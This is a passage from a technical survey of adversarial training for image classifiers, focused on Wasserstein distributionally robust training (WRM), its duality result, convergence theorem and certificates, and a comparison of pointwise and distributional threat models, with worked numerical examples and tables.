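Plain FGSM does not score 0% here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGM on held-out images, and that version would normally come from before any collapse. It is still 13 points behind the best PGM result. The random start is still unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs.

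Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGM. Whether they surpass it depends on which PGM result is used. The paper says that weight averaging was applied to every method, yet it lists PGM both with and without averaging, which adds six points. NuAT beats PGM without averaging by almost six points and trails PGM with averaging by 0.4. The comparison with averaging seems fairer, and it shows the best one-step methods coming very close to PGM in less than half the time.

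Pan's own remedy reaches about the same level. It tests the network against ten-step PGM after each pass through the data and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the outputs on ordinary and perturbed images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10, level with averaged PGM. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, it was 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point above the PGM reference with about half the computation. The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually collapses too.

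## Distributionally robust training with a Wasserstein penalty

FGM, IFGM and PGM all approximate a maximum that nobody can compute efficiently for neural networks in general. WRM replaces it with a problem that can sometimes be solved efficiently. The attacker may move an image any distance, but WRM subtracts a penalty for the move from the loss. If the penalty is large enough, there is a single best move, which gradient ascent finds. Sinha and colleagues derived WRM from a problem about distributions of images, and their guarantee is also about distributions.

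### The Wasserstein distance

Consider images with a single pixel. Distribution $Q$ has half its probability at brightness 0.2 and half at 0.6, while $P$ has half at 0.3 and half at 0.9. A plan for turning $Q$ into $P$ moves probability from one brightness to another. Suppose we measure each plan by the average squared distance that probability moves. Moving 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.9 gives ½ × (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.05. Moving 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.3 also produces $P$, but gives ½ × (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.29. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest value over all plans, here 0.05.

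A plan can also split the probability at a point. To turn $Q$ into a distribution with three quarters of its probability at 0.2 and one quarter at 0.6, we move half of what is at 0.6, at a cost of ¼ × 0.16 = 0.04. In general,

$$W_c(P,Q)=\min_{M}\;\sum_{z,\,z'}M(z,z')\,c(z,z'),$$

where the minimum is over all plans $M$ that turn one distribution into the other, $M(z,z')$ is the amount of probability that the plan moves between $z$ and $z'$, and $c(z,z')$ is the cost of that move. For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. For labeled images, Sinha and colleagues use

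$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\|_2^2 & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The infinite cost stops the attacker from changing labels. Many textbooks take the square root of the total cost, but Sinha and colleagues do not, so their distances are in squared units. For example, moving every image by 0.2 gives a distance of 0.04.

Other common measures of the difference between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. They suit an attacker who changes how often existing images appear. But adversarial examples are new images, and a distribution can contain new images while staying close to the training data in Wasserstein distance.

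### From distributions back to single images

The goal is to choose weights that minimize the worst expected loss over every distribution within distance $\rho$ of the data:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

Here $Z$ is an image with its label, and $Q$ is the data distribution, in practice the $n$ training images weighted equally. The limit $\rho$ applies to the average over images, so the attacker can move some images far and leave others unchanged.

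Searching over all distributions sounds harder than searching over the perturbations of one image, but a duality result reduces it to a separate problem for each image. Define the robust surrogate loss of an example $z_0$ as

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\},$$

the most the attacker can gain by moving that example, after paying $\gamma$ per unit of cost. Then

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\}.$$

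Half of this is easy to prove. Take any $P$ within distance $\rho$ and any $\gamma\ge0$. Since $\rho-W_c(P,Q)$ is not negative, adding $\gamma$ times it can only increase the expected loss:

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\big(\mathbb E_P[\ell]-\gamma W_c(P,Q)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is an average over the moves in the optimal transport plan, where each move contributes the loss at its destination minus $\gamma$ times its transport cost. No move from $z_0$ can contribute more than $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)$, so the left side of the duality result is at most the right side for every $\gamma$. The harder half of the proof shows that the two sides are equal at the best $\gamma$.

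Sinha and colleagues state the result for continuous losses and costs. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) extends it to any measurable loss and any transport cost, under a technical measurability condition. The network's smoothness therefore matters only for computing $\phi_\gamma$, not for reducing the problem to single images.

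Choosing $\rho$ in advance would require finding the matching $\gamma$ for every setting of the weights. Sinha and colleagues instead fix $\gamma$, minimize the average surrogate loss, and then measure the average squared distance the attacker moved the images, which is the achieved robustness $\hat\rho$. For a fixed $\gamma$, the average surrogate loss equals the maximum, over all distributions, of the expected loss minus $\gamma$ times the Wasserstein distance.

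The penalty is $\gamma$ times the squared Euclidean distance an image moves. In the main WRM experiment on MNIST, $\gamma$ was 0.04 × 9.21 = 0.37, so the penalty was 0.37 for moving an image a distance of 1 and 1.47 for a distance of 2. The attacker moves an image only if doing so raises the loss by more than the penalty. As $\gamma$ grows, fewer moves meet this condition, and WRM approaches ERM.

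### A loss with one dimension

Suppose an image has one pixel, starts at $x=0$, and has the loss $ax+\tfrac L2x^2$ with $a>0$. Here $a$ is the slope at the start and $L$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. With the cost $x^2$, the attacker maximizes

$$ax+\tfrac L2x^2-\gamma x^2=ax-\tfrac{2\gamma-L}{2}\,x^2.$$

If $2\gamma>L$, this is an upside-down parabola with a single peak at $x=a/(2\gamma-L)$ and a height of $a^2/\big(2(2\gamma-L)\big)$. If $2\gamma<L$, the parabola opens upward and there is no maximizer, because the loss rises faster than the cost and the attacker always gains by going further. With $2\gamma=L$ the expression is a rising straight line, which has no maximizer either. For $a=1$ and $L=2$:

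| Penalty γ | Best move | Surrogate loss | Squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1 or less | none | unbounded | unbounded |

The example also confirms the duality result. With a limit of $\rho=1$, the attacker raises the loss most by moving the pixel to $x=1$, where the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. The dual formula is lowest at $\gamma=1.5$, where it also equals 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 2.

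Real images have many pixels, and the loss curves differently in each direction. The penalty $\gamma\|x-x_0\|_2^2$ has curvature $2\gamma$ in every direction. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the loss gradient can change between any two images. If $2\gamma>L$, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere and has exactly one peak. Sinha and colleagues give the condition as $\gamma\ge L$, which covers any cost with a curvature of at least 1. Squared distance has a curvature of 2, so $\gamma>L/2$ is enough. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses this weaker condition.

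Gradient ascent finds a single peak quickly. In the example with $\gamma=2$, steps of 0.25 times the slope take the pixel from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, halving the remaining distance to 0.5 each time. After 15 steps the error is less than 0.0001. With $\gamma=0.5$, the same procedure gives 0.25, 0.56 and 0.95, and the steps keep growing. For a real network, the pixel range eventually stops the search or the loss levels off, and the search may then end on a peak that isn't the highest.

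### The training loop

WRM repeats these steps for a fixed penalty $\gamma$:

1. Draw a training image $x_0$ with its label $y$.
2. Set $x=x_0$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $g=\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)$.
4. Replace $x$ with $x+\eta\,[\,g-2\gamma(x-x_0)\,]$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
5. Repeat the gradient computation and the move, 15 times in total in the main experiments, and call the result $\hat x$.
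6. Replace the weights $\theta$ with $\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;\hat x,y)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
7. Draw another image and start again.

The term $-2\gamma(x-x_0)$ pulls the image back toward its starting point, and the pull grows with distance. The search settles where this pull balances the loss gradient $g$, at $x-x_0=g/(2\gamma)$, with $g$ measured at the final point. PGM scales each step to a set length and moves the image back only if it leaves the allowed region. WRM has no such region and doesn't rescale the gradient, so it moves an image further if the loss around it is steeper.

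For a large $\gamma$ the move is short and the gradient barely changes along the way. The surrogate loss is then approximately

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y)\approx\ell(\theta;x_0,y)+\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x_0,y)\|_2^2}{4\gamma}.$$

In this regime WRM is close to ordinary training with an added penalty on steep input gradients.

The weight update treats $\hat x$ as an ordinary training image, as in the other three methods. Danskin's theorem justifies this exactly for WRM when the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, but only loosely for PGM. Sinha and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, small changes in the weights produce only small changes in the best perturbation.

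The extra steps take about as long as they do for PGM. Sinha and colleagues report that WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, similar to other adversarial training.

### Smooth activations

An activation is the function a network applies to each number between layers. The most common one, ReLU, returns $\max(0,x)$. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$, so no finite $L$ limits how fast the slope can change, and the guarantee of a single peak fails for every $\gamma$.

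For the loss $\max(0,x)$, with a starting point of $x_0=-0.05$ and a penalty coefficient of $\gamma=2.5$, gradient ascent doesn't move because the slope at the start is zero. This gives a surrogate loss of 0. The maximum is at $x=0.15$, where the loss is 0.15 and the penalty is 2.5 × 0.2² = 0.10, so the surrogate loss is 0.05. Raising $\gamma$ makes this failure rarer but never removes it, since the search misses a better point whenever it starts less than $1/(4\gamma)$ to the left of the kink at $x=0$.

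Sinha and colleagues therefore use the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x-1$ for negative inputs. Its slope rises smoothly to 1 as the input approaches zero from below. The slope never changes faster than the input does, so $L=1$ and any $\gamma$ above one half is large enough. With the same starting point and penalty, the initial slope is 0.95 and gradient ascent goes straight to $x=0.15$. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, also works.

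They support this choice with a hardness result that they credit essentially to Katz and colleagues. When each input value may change within a fixed range, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for some choices of a ReLU network's weights. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that an efficient method for finding worst perturbations would also efficiently solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a logical formula can be true.

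This result shows that the problem is hard for some weights, but not that it is hard for the weights training produces. It also assumes a fixed range for each pixel (an infinity-norm budget), whereas WRM uses a Euclidean penalty. With ELU, a smooth activation, the problem can still have many peaks when $\gamma$ is small, but it has only one when $\gamma$ is above a certain threshold.

The choice of norm matters for the same reason. Sinha and colleagues also tried WRM with the squared infinity norm as the cost. This cost depends only on the pixel that has changed the most, so changing any other pixel by a smaller amount does not increase it. The penalty then adds no curvature in those directions, and the guarantee does not apply. They propose a different search procedure for this case, which they call a heuristic.

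### The convergence theorem

Let $F(\theta)$ be the average surrogate loss. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ exceeds the curvature limit $L_{zz}$, then after $T$ training steps with a suitable learning rate,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}}+\frac{4L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L_{zz}}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies between training examples, $\Delta_F$ is an upper bound on how far $F$ can fall from its starting value, and $\epsilon$ is how far each inner search may fall short of the true maximum. The constants $L_{zz}$ and $L_{\theta z}$ limit how fast the loss gradients with respect to the image and the weights, respectively, can change as the image changes. The constant $L_\phi$ limits how fast the gradient of $F$ can change as the weights change, and it includes a term proportional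 to $1/(\gamma-L_{zz})$.

The left side is the average squared slope of the robust objective during training. The first term on the right halves whenever training runs four times as long, the same rate as ordinary training on a smooth loss. The second term comes from imperfect inner searches, and longer training does not reduce it. Both terms grow without bound as $\gamma$ falls toward $L_{zz}$.

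Under the theorem, WRM approaches a point where the robust objective is flat. The weights at that point may not be the best, or even good, but ordinary training of neural networks has no stronger guarantee of this kind. PGM training lacks even this guarantee because its inner search may miss the maximum by an unknown amount.

The assumptions require the same constants to hold for every setting of the weights, but a network's loss curves more sharply as its weights grow. No single $\gamma$ is therefore large enough unless something limits the size of the weights.

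### The certificate

The certificate is an upper bound on the worst expected loss. Suppose the loss never exceeds some fixed value in size. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the choice of training set,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

for all weights, all $\rho$ and all $\gamma$ at once. Here $P_0$ is the distribution that the training images come from, and $\epsilon_n(t)$ allows for having only $n$ of them. The bound holds for weights from any training method, though WRM should do well on it because WRM minimizes the average surrogate loss. At $\rho=\hat\rho$, the first two terms equal the worst expected loss around the training set exactly. At other values of $\rho$ the bound is looser.

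The formula holds without concavity, but computing it requires concavity. Each $\phi_\gamma$ is a maximum, and a search that stops at a lower peak returns a value that is too small. The sum is then also too small and may no longer be an upper bound. Attacks can underestimate the maximum in the same way. A certificate avoids this error only if the search provably finds the maximum.

The allowance $\epsilon_n(t)$ is another obstacle. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the training set grows, but it increases with the complexity of the network. In one version of the theorem, its main part is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights, so the bound isn't useful for a network with more weights than training images. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave $\epsilon_n(t)$ out of their plots. Without it,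 the plotted curve is at best a proved bound for distributions near the training set. The curve nearly matched the worst-case loss they measured on test data around $\hat\rho$, but they also used gradient ascent to measure that loss.

There is also a version for a fixed set of labeled test images that needs no such allowance:

$$\frac1{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i\;\sup_{z:\,c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

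The left side is the average worst-case loss when the attacker can move each test image by up to $\sqrt\rho$, as in an ordinary Euclidean attack. It is therefore the more useful version for comparing classifiers, provided the inner searches succeed.

Both versions bound only an average loss, so they can't show whether the classifier will label a particular image correctly. They do give a rough bound on the error rate. A misclassified image has a probability of at most one half on its correct label, so its loss is at least 0.69, and the error rate is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. With the MNIST penalty of 0.37 and a Euclidean distance of 0.92, which is 0.10 on the scaled axis, the term $\gamma\rho$ alone is 0.31. The certificate's upper bound on the error rate is then at least 45%, however low the surrogate loss. Beyond about 0.15 on that axis, the bound exceeds 100%, so every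 image could be misclassified. Reducing $\gamma$ would shrink this term but make the inner problem harder to solve.

Lower worst-case loss doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Suppose two classifiers face the same worst-case attack on ten images from two classes. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every image, so it makes no errors and its average loss is 0.67. The second gives the correct label a probability of 0.49 on nine images and 0.99 on the tenth. It is wrong on 90% of them, but its average loss is lower, at 0.64.

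Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that this problem is general. With cross-entropy, the loss used in these experiments, a classifier that misclassifies nearly every input under attack can have a lower worst-case loss than one that makes no errors. Worst-case loss and worst-case error are certain to rank classifiers the same way only if the loss just counts errors, apart from a constant for each label. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose estimated worst-case losses and errors ranked them in opposite orders, so a better certificate does not prove better robust accuracy.

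### Whether the guarantee covers the trained classifiers

The theory fits best in a small experiment with artificial data. Sinha and colleagues drew points in the plane from a normal distribution, labeled each by whether it fell inside or outside a circle, and removed the points near the circle. They trained networks with hidden layers of four and two units. For the ELU network, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data at $\gamma=2$. WRM gave this network a nearly circular boundary, while ERM and FGM gave lopsided ones. WRM also gave a lopsided boundary with ReLU, which they attribute to the lack of a guarantee for ReLU. These results are suggestive, but they come from a few small networks, and lopsided boundaries could have other causes.

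On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues used ELU networks but did not choose $\gamma$ to make the inner problem concave, and they describe this as training "in an unprincipled manner". After training at the main setting, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the 60,000 training images, leaving about 1,200 for which it was not. At the larger training budget, where $\gamma$ was half as large, strong concavity failed for over 10%, or more than 6,000 images. They say they no longer have a guarantee at that budget. Strictly speaking, they had none at 98% either, because both the convergence theorem and the computed certificate need the inner search to succeed on every image.

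Covering 98% of the images is still useful. If the search found the true maximum on those images and fell short by 5 units of loss on each of the rest, the average surrogate loss would be only 0.1 too low. But the 98% may be too high. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately, by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training image. This gives the curvature only at the image itself, but the guarantee also needs the curvature to stay low wherever the attacker might move the image. The check also covers only the final weights, not those during training.

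A stricter approach is to calculate a limit on the curvature that holds for every image. Sinha and colleagues derive one from the network's weights. For each layer, take the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. For a network with ELU after every layer, let $\alpha_j$ be the product of these factors over the first $j$ layers. With $m$ layers, the curvature is at most

$$\sqrt2\,\alpha_m(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_m)+\alpha_m^2.$$

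For four layers that each lengthen vectors by up to a factor of 2, this limit is about 930, and it rises to about 1.1 million if the factor is 5. The formula assumes that some image reaches the worst case in every layer at once, which may never happen.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Sinha and colleagues tested whether WRM could satisfy this limit on MNIST and still be useful. They trained networks at a wide range of penalties and attacked them with infinity-norm PGM. They also tried penalizing large weights, which lowers the limit. The table shows a selection of their results:

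| Penalty on weights | Training | Limit on curvature | Error without attack | Error at a budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% |
| None | WRM, γ = 1 | 1,230,000 | 1.5% | 11.2% |
| None | WRM, γ = 100 | 1,810,000 | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| None | WRM, γ = 10,000,000 | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.6% |
| Mild | ERM | 7,770 | 4.5% | 31.8% |
| Mild | WRM, γ = 1 | 8,690 | 4.1% | 18.3% |
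| Mild | WRM, γ = 10,000 | 7,750 | 4.8% | 32.9% |
| Strong | ERM | 576 | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Strong | WRM, γ = 1 | 587 | 11.7% | 36.4% |
| Strong | WRM, γ = 1,000 | 804 | 11.5% | 43.6% |

At $\gamma=1$, WRM cut the error under attack from 96.5% to 11.2% without increasing the error on ordinary images. But for that network, the guarantee would have required a $\gamma$ above a million, or above about 600,000 with the less demanding condition for squared distance. At penalties that large, WRM performed the same as ERM, as expected, since the attacker moves an image by $g/(2\gamma)$. With a gradient $g$ of length 10 and a $\gamma$ of a million, the image moves by 0.000005, far less than one step of brightness in an image file.

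Penalizing the weights brought the limit down by a factor of hundreds or thousands. But at every strength of the weight penalty, the WRM networks that satisfied the limit did about as well under attack as ERM with the same penalty. Sinha and colleagues could not find a network that satisfied the limit, had less than 10% error on ordinary images, and was clearly more robust than ERM.

On its own, the mild weight penalty cut ERM's error under attack from 96.5% to 31.8%, though it tripled the error on ordinary images. But when added to WRM at $\gamma=1$, it raised the error under attack from 11.2% to 18.3%. The most robust network in these experiments was thus one of the furthest from satisfying the limit.

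WRM's inner search probably still finds the right answer for most images. At the main MNIST setting, the penalty has a curvature of only 2 × 0.37 = 0.74, which was enough for concavity at 98% of the training images. The loss at those images therefore curves less than 0.74 in every direction. The formula gives limits of over a million for unregularized networks of this kind, so it evidently overestimates typical curvature enormously. The concavity result is an observation about trained networks and doesn't prove that the search will succeed.

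Sinha and colleagues did satisfy the limit in one experiment with photographs of 120 dog breeds. They let the attacker change the features that a large pretrained network computes from each photograph, not the pixels, so only a small classifier on top of those features had to be smooth. Its curvature limit was 822.5, and they set $\gamma$ to 100,000. For attacks on the pixels, the limit for the whole network was too large to be useful, so they set $\gamma$ to 1 without a guarantee.

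They acknowledge that for small $\gamma$, "WRM becomes a heuristic like other methods", and they recommend it for small to moderate perturbations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues go further and argue that a penalty large enough to make the problem concave keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that training reduces to ERM. The MNIST results support this argument if the penalty has to satisfy a proved limit, but they are less clear for smaller penalties at which the problem is still concave for most images.

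### Guarantees without concavity

Without concavity, gradient ascent can be too weak, and it can also move the data farther than necessary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with two data points in the plane, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and a loss with two separate peaks. Gradient ascent moves the first point to (2.17, 1.98) and the second to (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the two destinations would produce the same perturbed data with a total of 28.0. The average squared distance moved is therefore larger than the Wasserstein distance, so $\hat\rho$ can overstate how far the distribution has moved if the inner search fails.

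Their remedy is to switch each image, after some steps of ascent, to whichever perturbed image in the batch gives it the highest loss minus cost, and then continue the ascent from there. They prove that this comes arbitrarily close to the true maximum for every positive penalty, with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. The proof assumes that the data could fall anywhere in the space. In a space with thousands of dimensions, getting close to the maximum may take an impractically large batch, so the theorem is a reason to try the method but offers little guarantee for a particular network.

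Birrell and Shen (2026) relax the smoothness assumption in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. They assume instead that the loss is bounded and has a limited slope, which a ReLU network can satisfy. They show that weights that do well on the worst distribution near the training set also do nearly as well as possible on the worst distribution near the true distribution. Unlike that of one earlier bound, their error term does not grow as $\rho$ shrinks, but it depends on a measure of network complexity similar to the one in Sinha and colleagues' certificate. Any error in solving the training problem is added to this term. The result addresses whether robustness carries over to new data, but it does not show how to find the worst perturbation.

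A limit on the slope of the loss also gives a simple certificate, at least when the transport cost is the distance rather than its square. If the loss can rise by at most $K$ per unit of distance, moving the data an average distance of $\rho$ raises the expected loss by at most $K\rho$. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that such bounds are often far too pessimistic. Chu instead takes the largest rise in loss for any training image within each distance, and draws the lowest concave curve that stays above it. The height of this curve at $\rho$ bounds the rise in expected loss, even for losses with kinks or unlimited slopes. Computing the largest rise exactly is as hard as finding the worst perturbation, so for neural networks Chu replaces it with a looser quantity that can be computed layer by layer.

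## A limit on each image and a limit on the average

FGM, IFGM and PGM train against a pointwise attack, in which the attacker may move each image by up to $\varepsilon$. Sinha and colleagues derived WRM from a distributional attack, in which a Wasserstein ball limits only the average squared distance over all the images. The attacker can therefore barely move some images and move others a long way.

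An attack can reduce accuracy much more when the limit is on the average perturbation instead of on each image. Le and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255 in the infinity norm. Its accuracy fell to 55.5% under their strongest attack with a limit on each image, and to 25.2% under their strongest attack with a limit on the average squared perturbation size.

### Two images

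Suppose a data set has two images, and the loss on each is a linear function of its pixel values. If the gradient has a Euclidean norm of 1 for the first image and 3 for the second, moving each image a distance $d$ along its gradient adds $d$ to the first loss and $3d$ to the second.

With a penalty of $\gamma=1$, the attacker moves each image by the distance $d$ that maximizes $gd-d^2$, where $g$ is the gradient norm. That distance is $g/2$, so the first image ($g=1$) moves 0.5 and the second ($g=3$) moves 1.5. The average squared distance is (0.25 + 2.25) / 2 = 1.25, and its square root is 1.118. The losses rise by 0.5 and 4.5, an average of 2.5.

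A pointwise attacker with a limit of 1.118 moves both images by 1.118, which raises the losses by 1.118 and 3.354, an average of only 2.236. The root-mean-square distance is the same in both attacks, but the distributional attacker puts more of the distance into the image where each unit adds three times as much loss. Putting all of it into that image would exceed the limit sooner, because each image's distance is squared before averaging.

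No other division of the same budget does better. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $g_id_i$ is at most the root-mean-square gradient norm times the root-mean-square distance, with equality when each distance is proportional to its gradient norm. For $n$ images and a limit of $\delta$, the largest average increases in loss are therefore

$$\text{distributional: }\;\delta\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2},\qquad\text{pointwise: }\;\delta\,\frac1n\sum_i g_i.$$

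The two gains are equal only if every image has the same gradient norm. If one image in a hundred had a gradient norm of 100 and the rest had a norm of 1, the distributional attacker would gain about five times as much as the attacker with a limit on each image. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same formulas hold approximately for neural networks when $\delta$ is small.

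### Raising the loss and causing errors

When only the average perturbation is limited, an attacker makes the largest changes to the images where the loss rises fastest. With cross-entropy, those tend to be images the network already misclassifies. In a two-class problem, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two scores is one minus the probability of the correct label. The slope is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and 0.99 when it is 0.01. If the scores are equally sensitive to changes in both images, a small WRM attack moves the misclassified image 99 times as far as the other.

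An attacker who wants errors has no reason to touch that image. What matters then is how far each image is from its nearest mistake. Suppose four images are 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 3 away. A pointwise attacker with a limit of 1 can reach mistakes on the first two. A distributional attacker with a limit of 1 on the average square has a total of 4 to spend, and the first three images cost 0.04 + 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.84. The fourth would cost 9, which is too much. (The Wasserstein ball also lets the attacker move a fraction of an image's probability, so the remaining 2.16 would buy 24% of the fourth.)

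Le and colleagues credit Ho-Nguyen and Wright with showing that an attacker can cause the most errors under a limit on average movement by solving a knapsack problem. The attacker starts with the images that need to move least to be misclassified and stops at the limit. The hard part is finding how far each image must move. Bai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is a poor guide for such an attack, because the attacker should leave misclassified images alone and move confidently classified ones further. WRM therefore does not train against the attacker who causes the most errors with the same average movement.

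### The pointwise limit is a Wasserstein ball too

The Wasserstein distance comes in different orders. For an order $p$ of at least 1,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_M\sum_{z,z'}M(z,z')\,d(z,z')^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $M$ is a transport plan as before and $d$ is the distance between two images, still infinite if their labels differ. The squared cost in WRM is $W_2^2$, so a limit of $\rho$ on that cost is a radius of $\sqrt\rho$ in $W_2$.

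A higher order $p$ gives more weight to the longest moves. For distances of 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1 at order 1, 1.118 at order 2 and 1.40 at order 10. As $p$ grows, the average approaches the largest distance, 1.5. So the infinity-order distance $W_\infty$ is the longest move in the plan that keeps its longest move as short as possible.

A limit of $\varepsilon$ on $W_\infty$ means that all the probability starting at an image stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. The attacker can split an image's probability among several destinations, but the average loss over those destinations can't exceed the loss at the worst of them. So the best attack is to send each image to its worst allowed point, which is the inner maximization in ordinary adversarial training.

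Pydi and Jog (2019) prove the equivalence for general distributions in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes a version of it. With continuous distributions, the worst loss near each image may be too irregular a function to have a well-defined average, a problem that does not arise with a finite training set. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which the equivalence holds.

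### At the same radius, the distributional attacker is at least as strong

In 2017, the same year as the first WRM paper, Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that a distributional attacker of any order can do at least as much damage as a pointwise attacker with the same radius. The proof is short:

1. Find the worst perturbation within $\varepsilon$ of each image, and move every image there.
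2. No image has moved further than $\varepsilon$, so the average of the distances to the power $p$ is at most $\varepsilon^p$.
3. The new distribution is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the original in $W_p$.
4. The distributional attacker may choose this distribution or a worse one.

The two-image example shows how much stronger the attacker gets at lower orders. The radius is 1.118 in every row.

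| Order $p$ | First image moves | Second image moves | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.236 | 3.354 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.262 | 2.331 |
| ∞ | 1.118 | 1.118 | 2.236 |

A network's pointwise worst-case loss is thus no higher than its distributional worst-case loss. Staib and Jegelka saw this as a reason to hope for robustness on new images. If the true distribution is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training set, a ball of radius $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ around the training set contains every distribution within $\varepsilon_2$ of the true one. Training on this ball would then protect against pointwise attacks of size $\varepsilon_2$ on images the network has never seen. But $\varepsilon_1$ may be large. Sinha and colleagues point out that the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its source distribution can shrink very slowly as the sample grows,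 even in a moderate number of dimensions, and MNIST images have 784.

The inequality compares two attacks on the same network, but training against each attack produces a different network. Training against the stronger attacker may reduce the distributional loss by allowing a higher pointwise loss.

In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST experiment, their training method stores a separate distance for every training image, starting at 0.1 in the infinity norm. For each batch, it pools the stored distances into one budget, searches for the worst joint perturbation within that budget, and stores the new distances. Under an IFGM attack, a version with several search steps had lower error than WRM, but ordinary IFGM training had the lowest error, and even FGM training was competitive. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their search may not have found the worst case, or that their training had traded away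 some pointwise robustness.

As they raised the order from 2 to 7, the stored distances clustered around 0.1 and the results of their one-step version approached those of FGM, as the theory predicts. Their comparison with WRM is less informative because they set $\gamma$ to 0.001, the best of nine values they tried. At that value, the penalty for moving an image a distance of 10 was only 0.1 in units of loss, and there is little reason to expect the inner problem to be concave. Sinha and colleagues' main MNIST penalty was about 370 times larger.

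### The order and the pixel norm

Both threat models need a pixel norm to measure the change within one image, and this choice is separate from the choice of order. Unfortunately, the norm and the order are both usually written as 2 or ∞. Bai and colleagues describe the order as "image-wise flexibility" and the pixel norm as "pixel-wise flexibility".

Suppose an attacker changes the two pixels of one image by 0.3 and 0.4 and leaves a second image alone. The pixel norm gives the size of the first change, which is 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 0.4 in the infinity norm. The order determines how that distance is combined with the second image's distance of zero. With the Euclidean norm, the result is √(0.25 / 2) = 0.354 at order 2 and 0.5 at order ∞. With the infinity norm, it is 0.283 at order 2 and 0.4 at order ∞.

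All four combinations occur in the methods under comparison:

| | Euclidean pixel norm | Infinity pixel norm |
|---|---|---|
| Order 2, a limit on the average square | WRM | WRM with the squared infinity norm as its cost; Staib and Jegelka's main method |
| Order ∞, a limit on each image | FGM, IFGM and PGM in Sinha and colleagues' main experiments | FGSM; PGM as Mądry and colleagues used it |

In the main MNIST plots of Sinha and colleagues, the "∞-norm" is taken over the pixels. The PGM attacks in both plots limit the change to each image, so they test WRM against a pointwise attacker, although WRM comes from a distributional threat model.

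### A fixed penalty and a fixed budget

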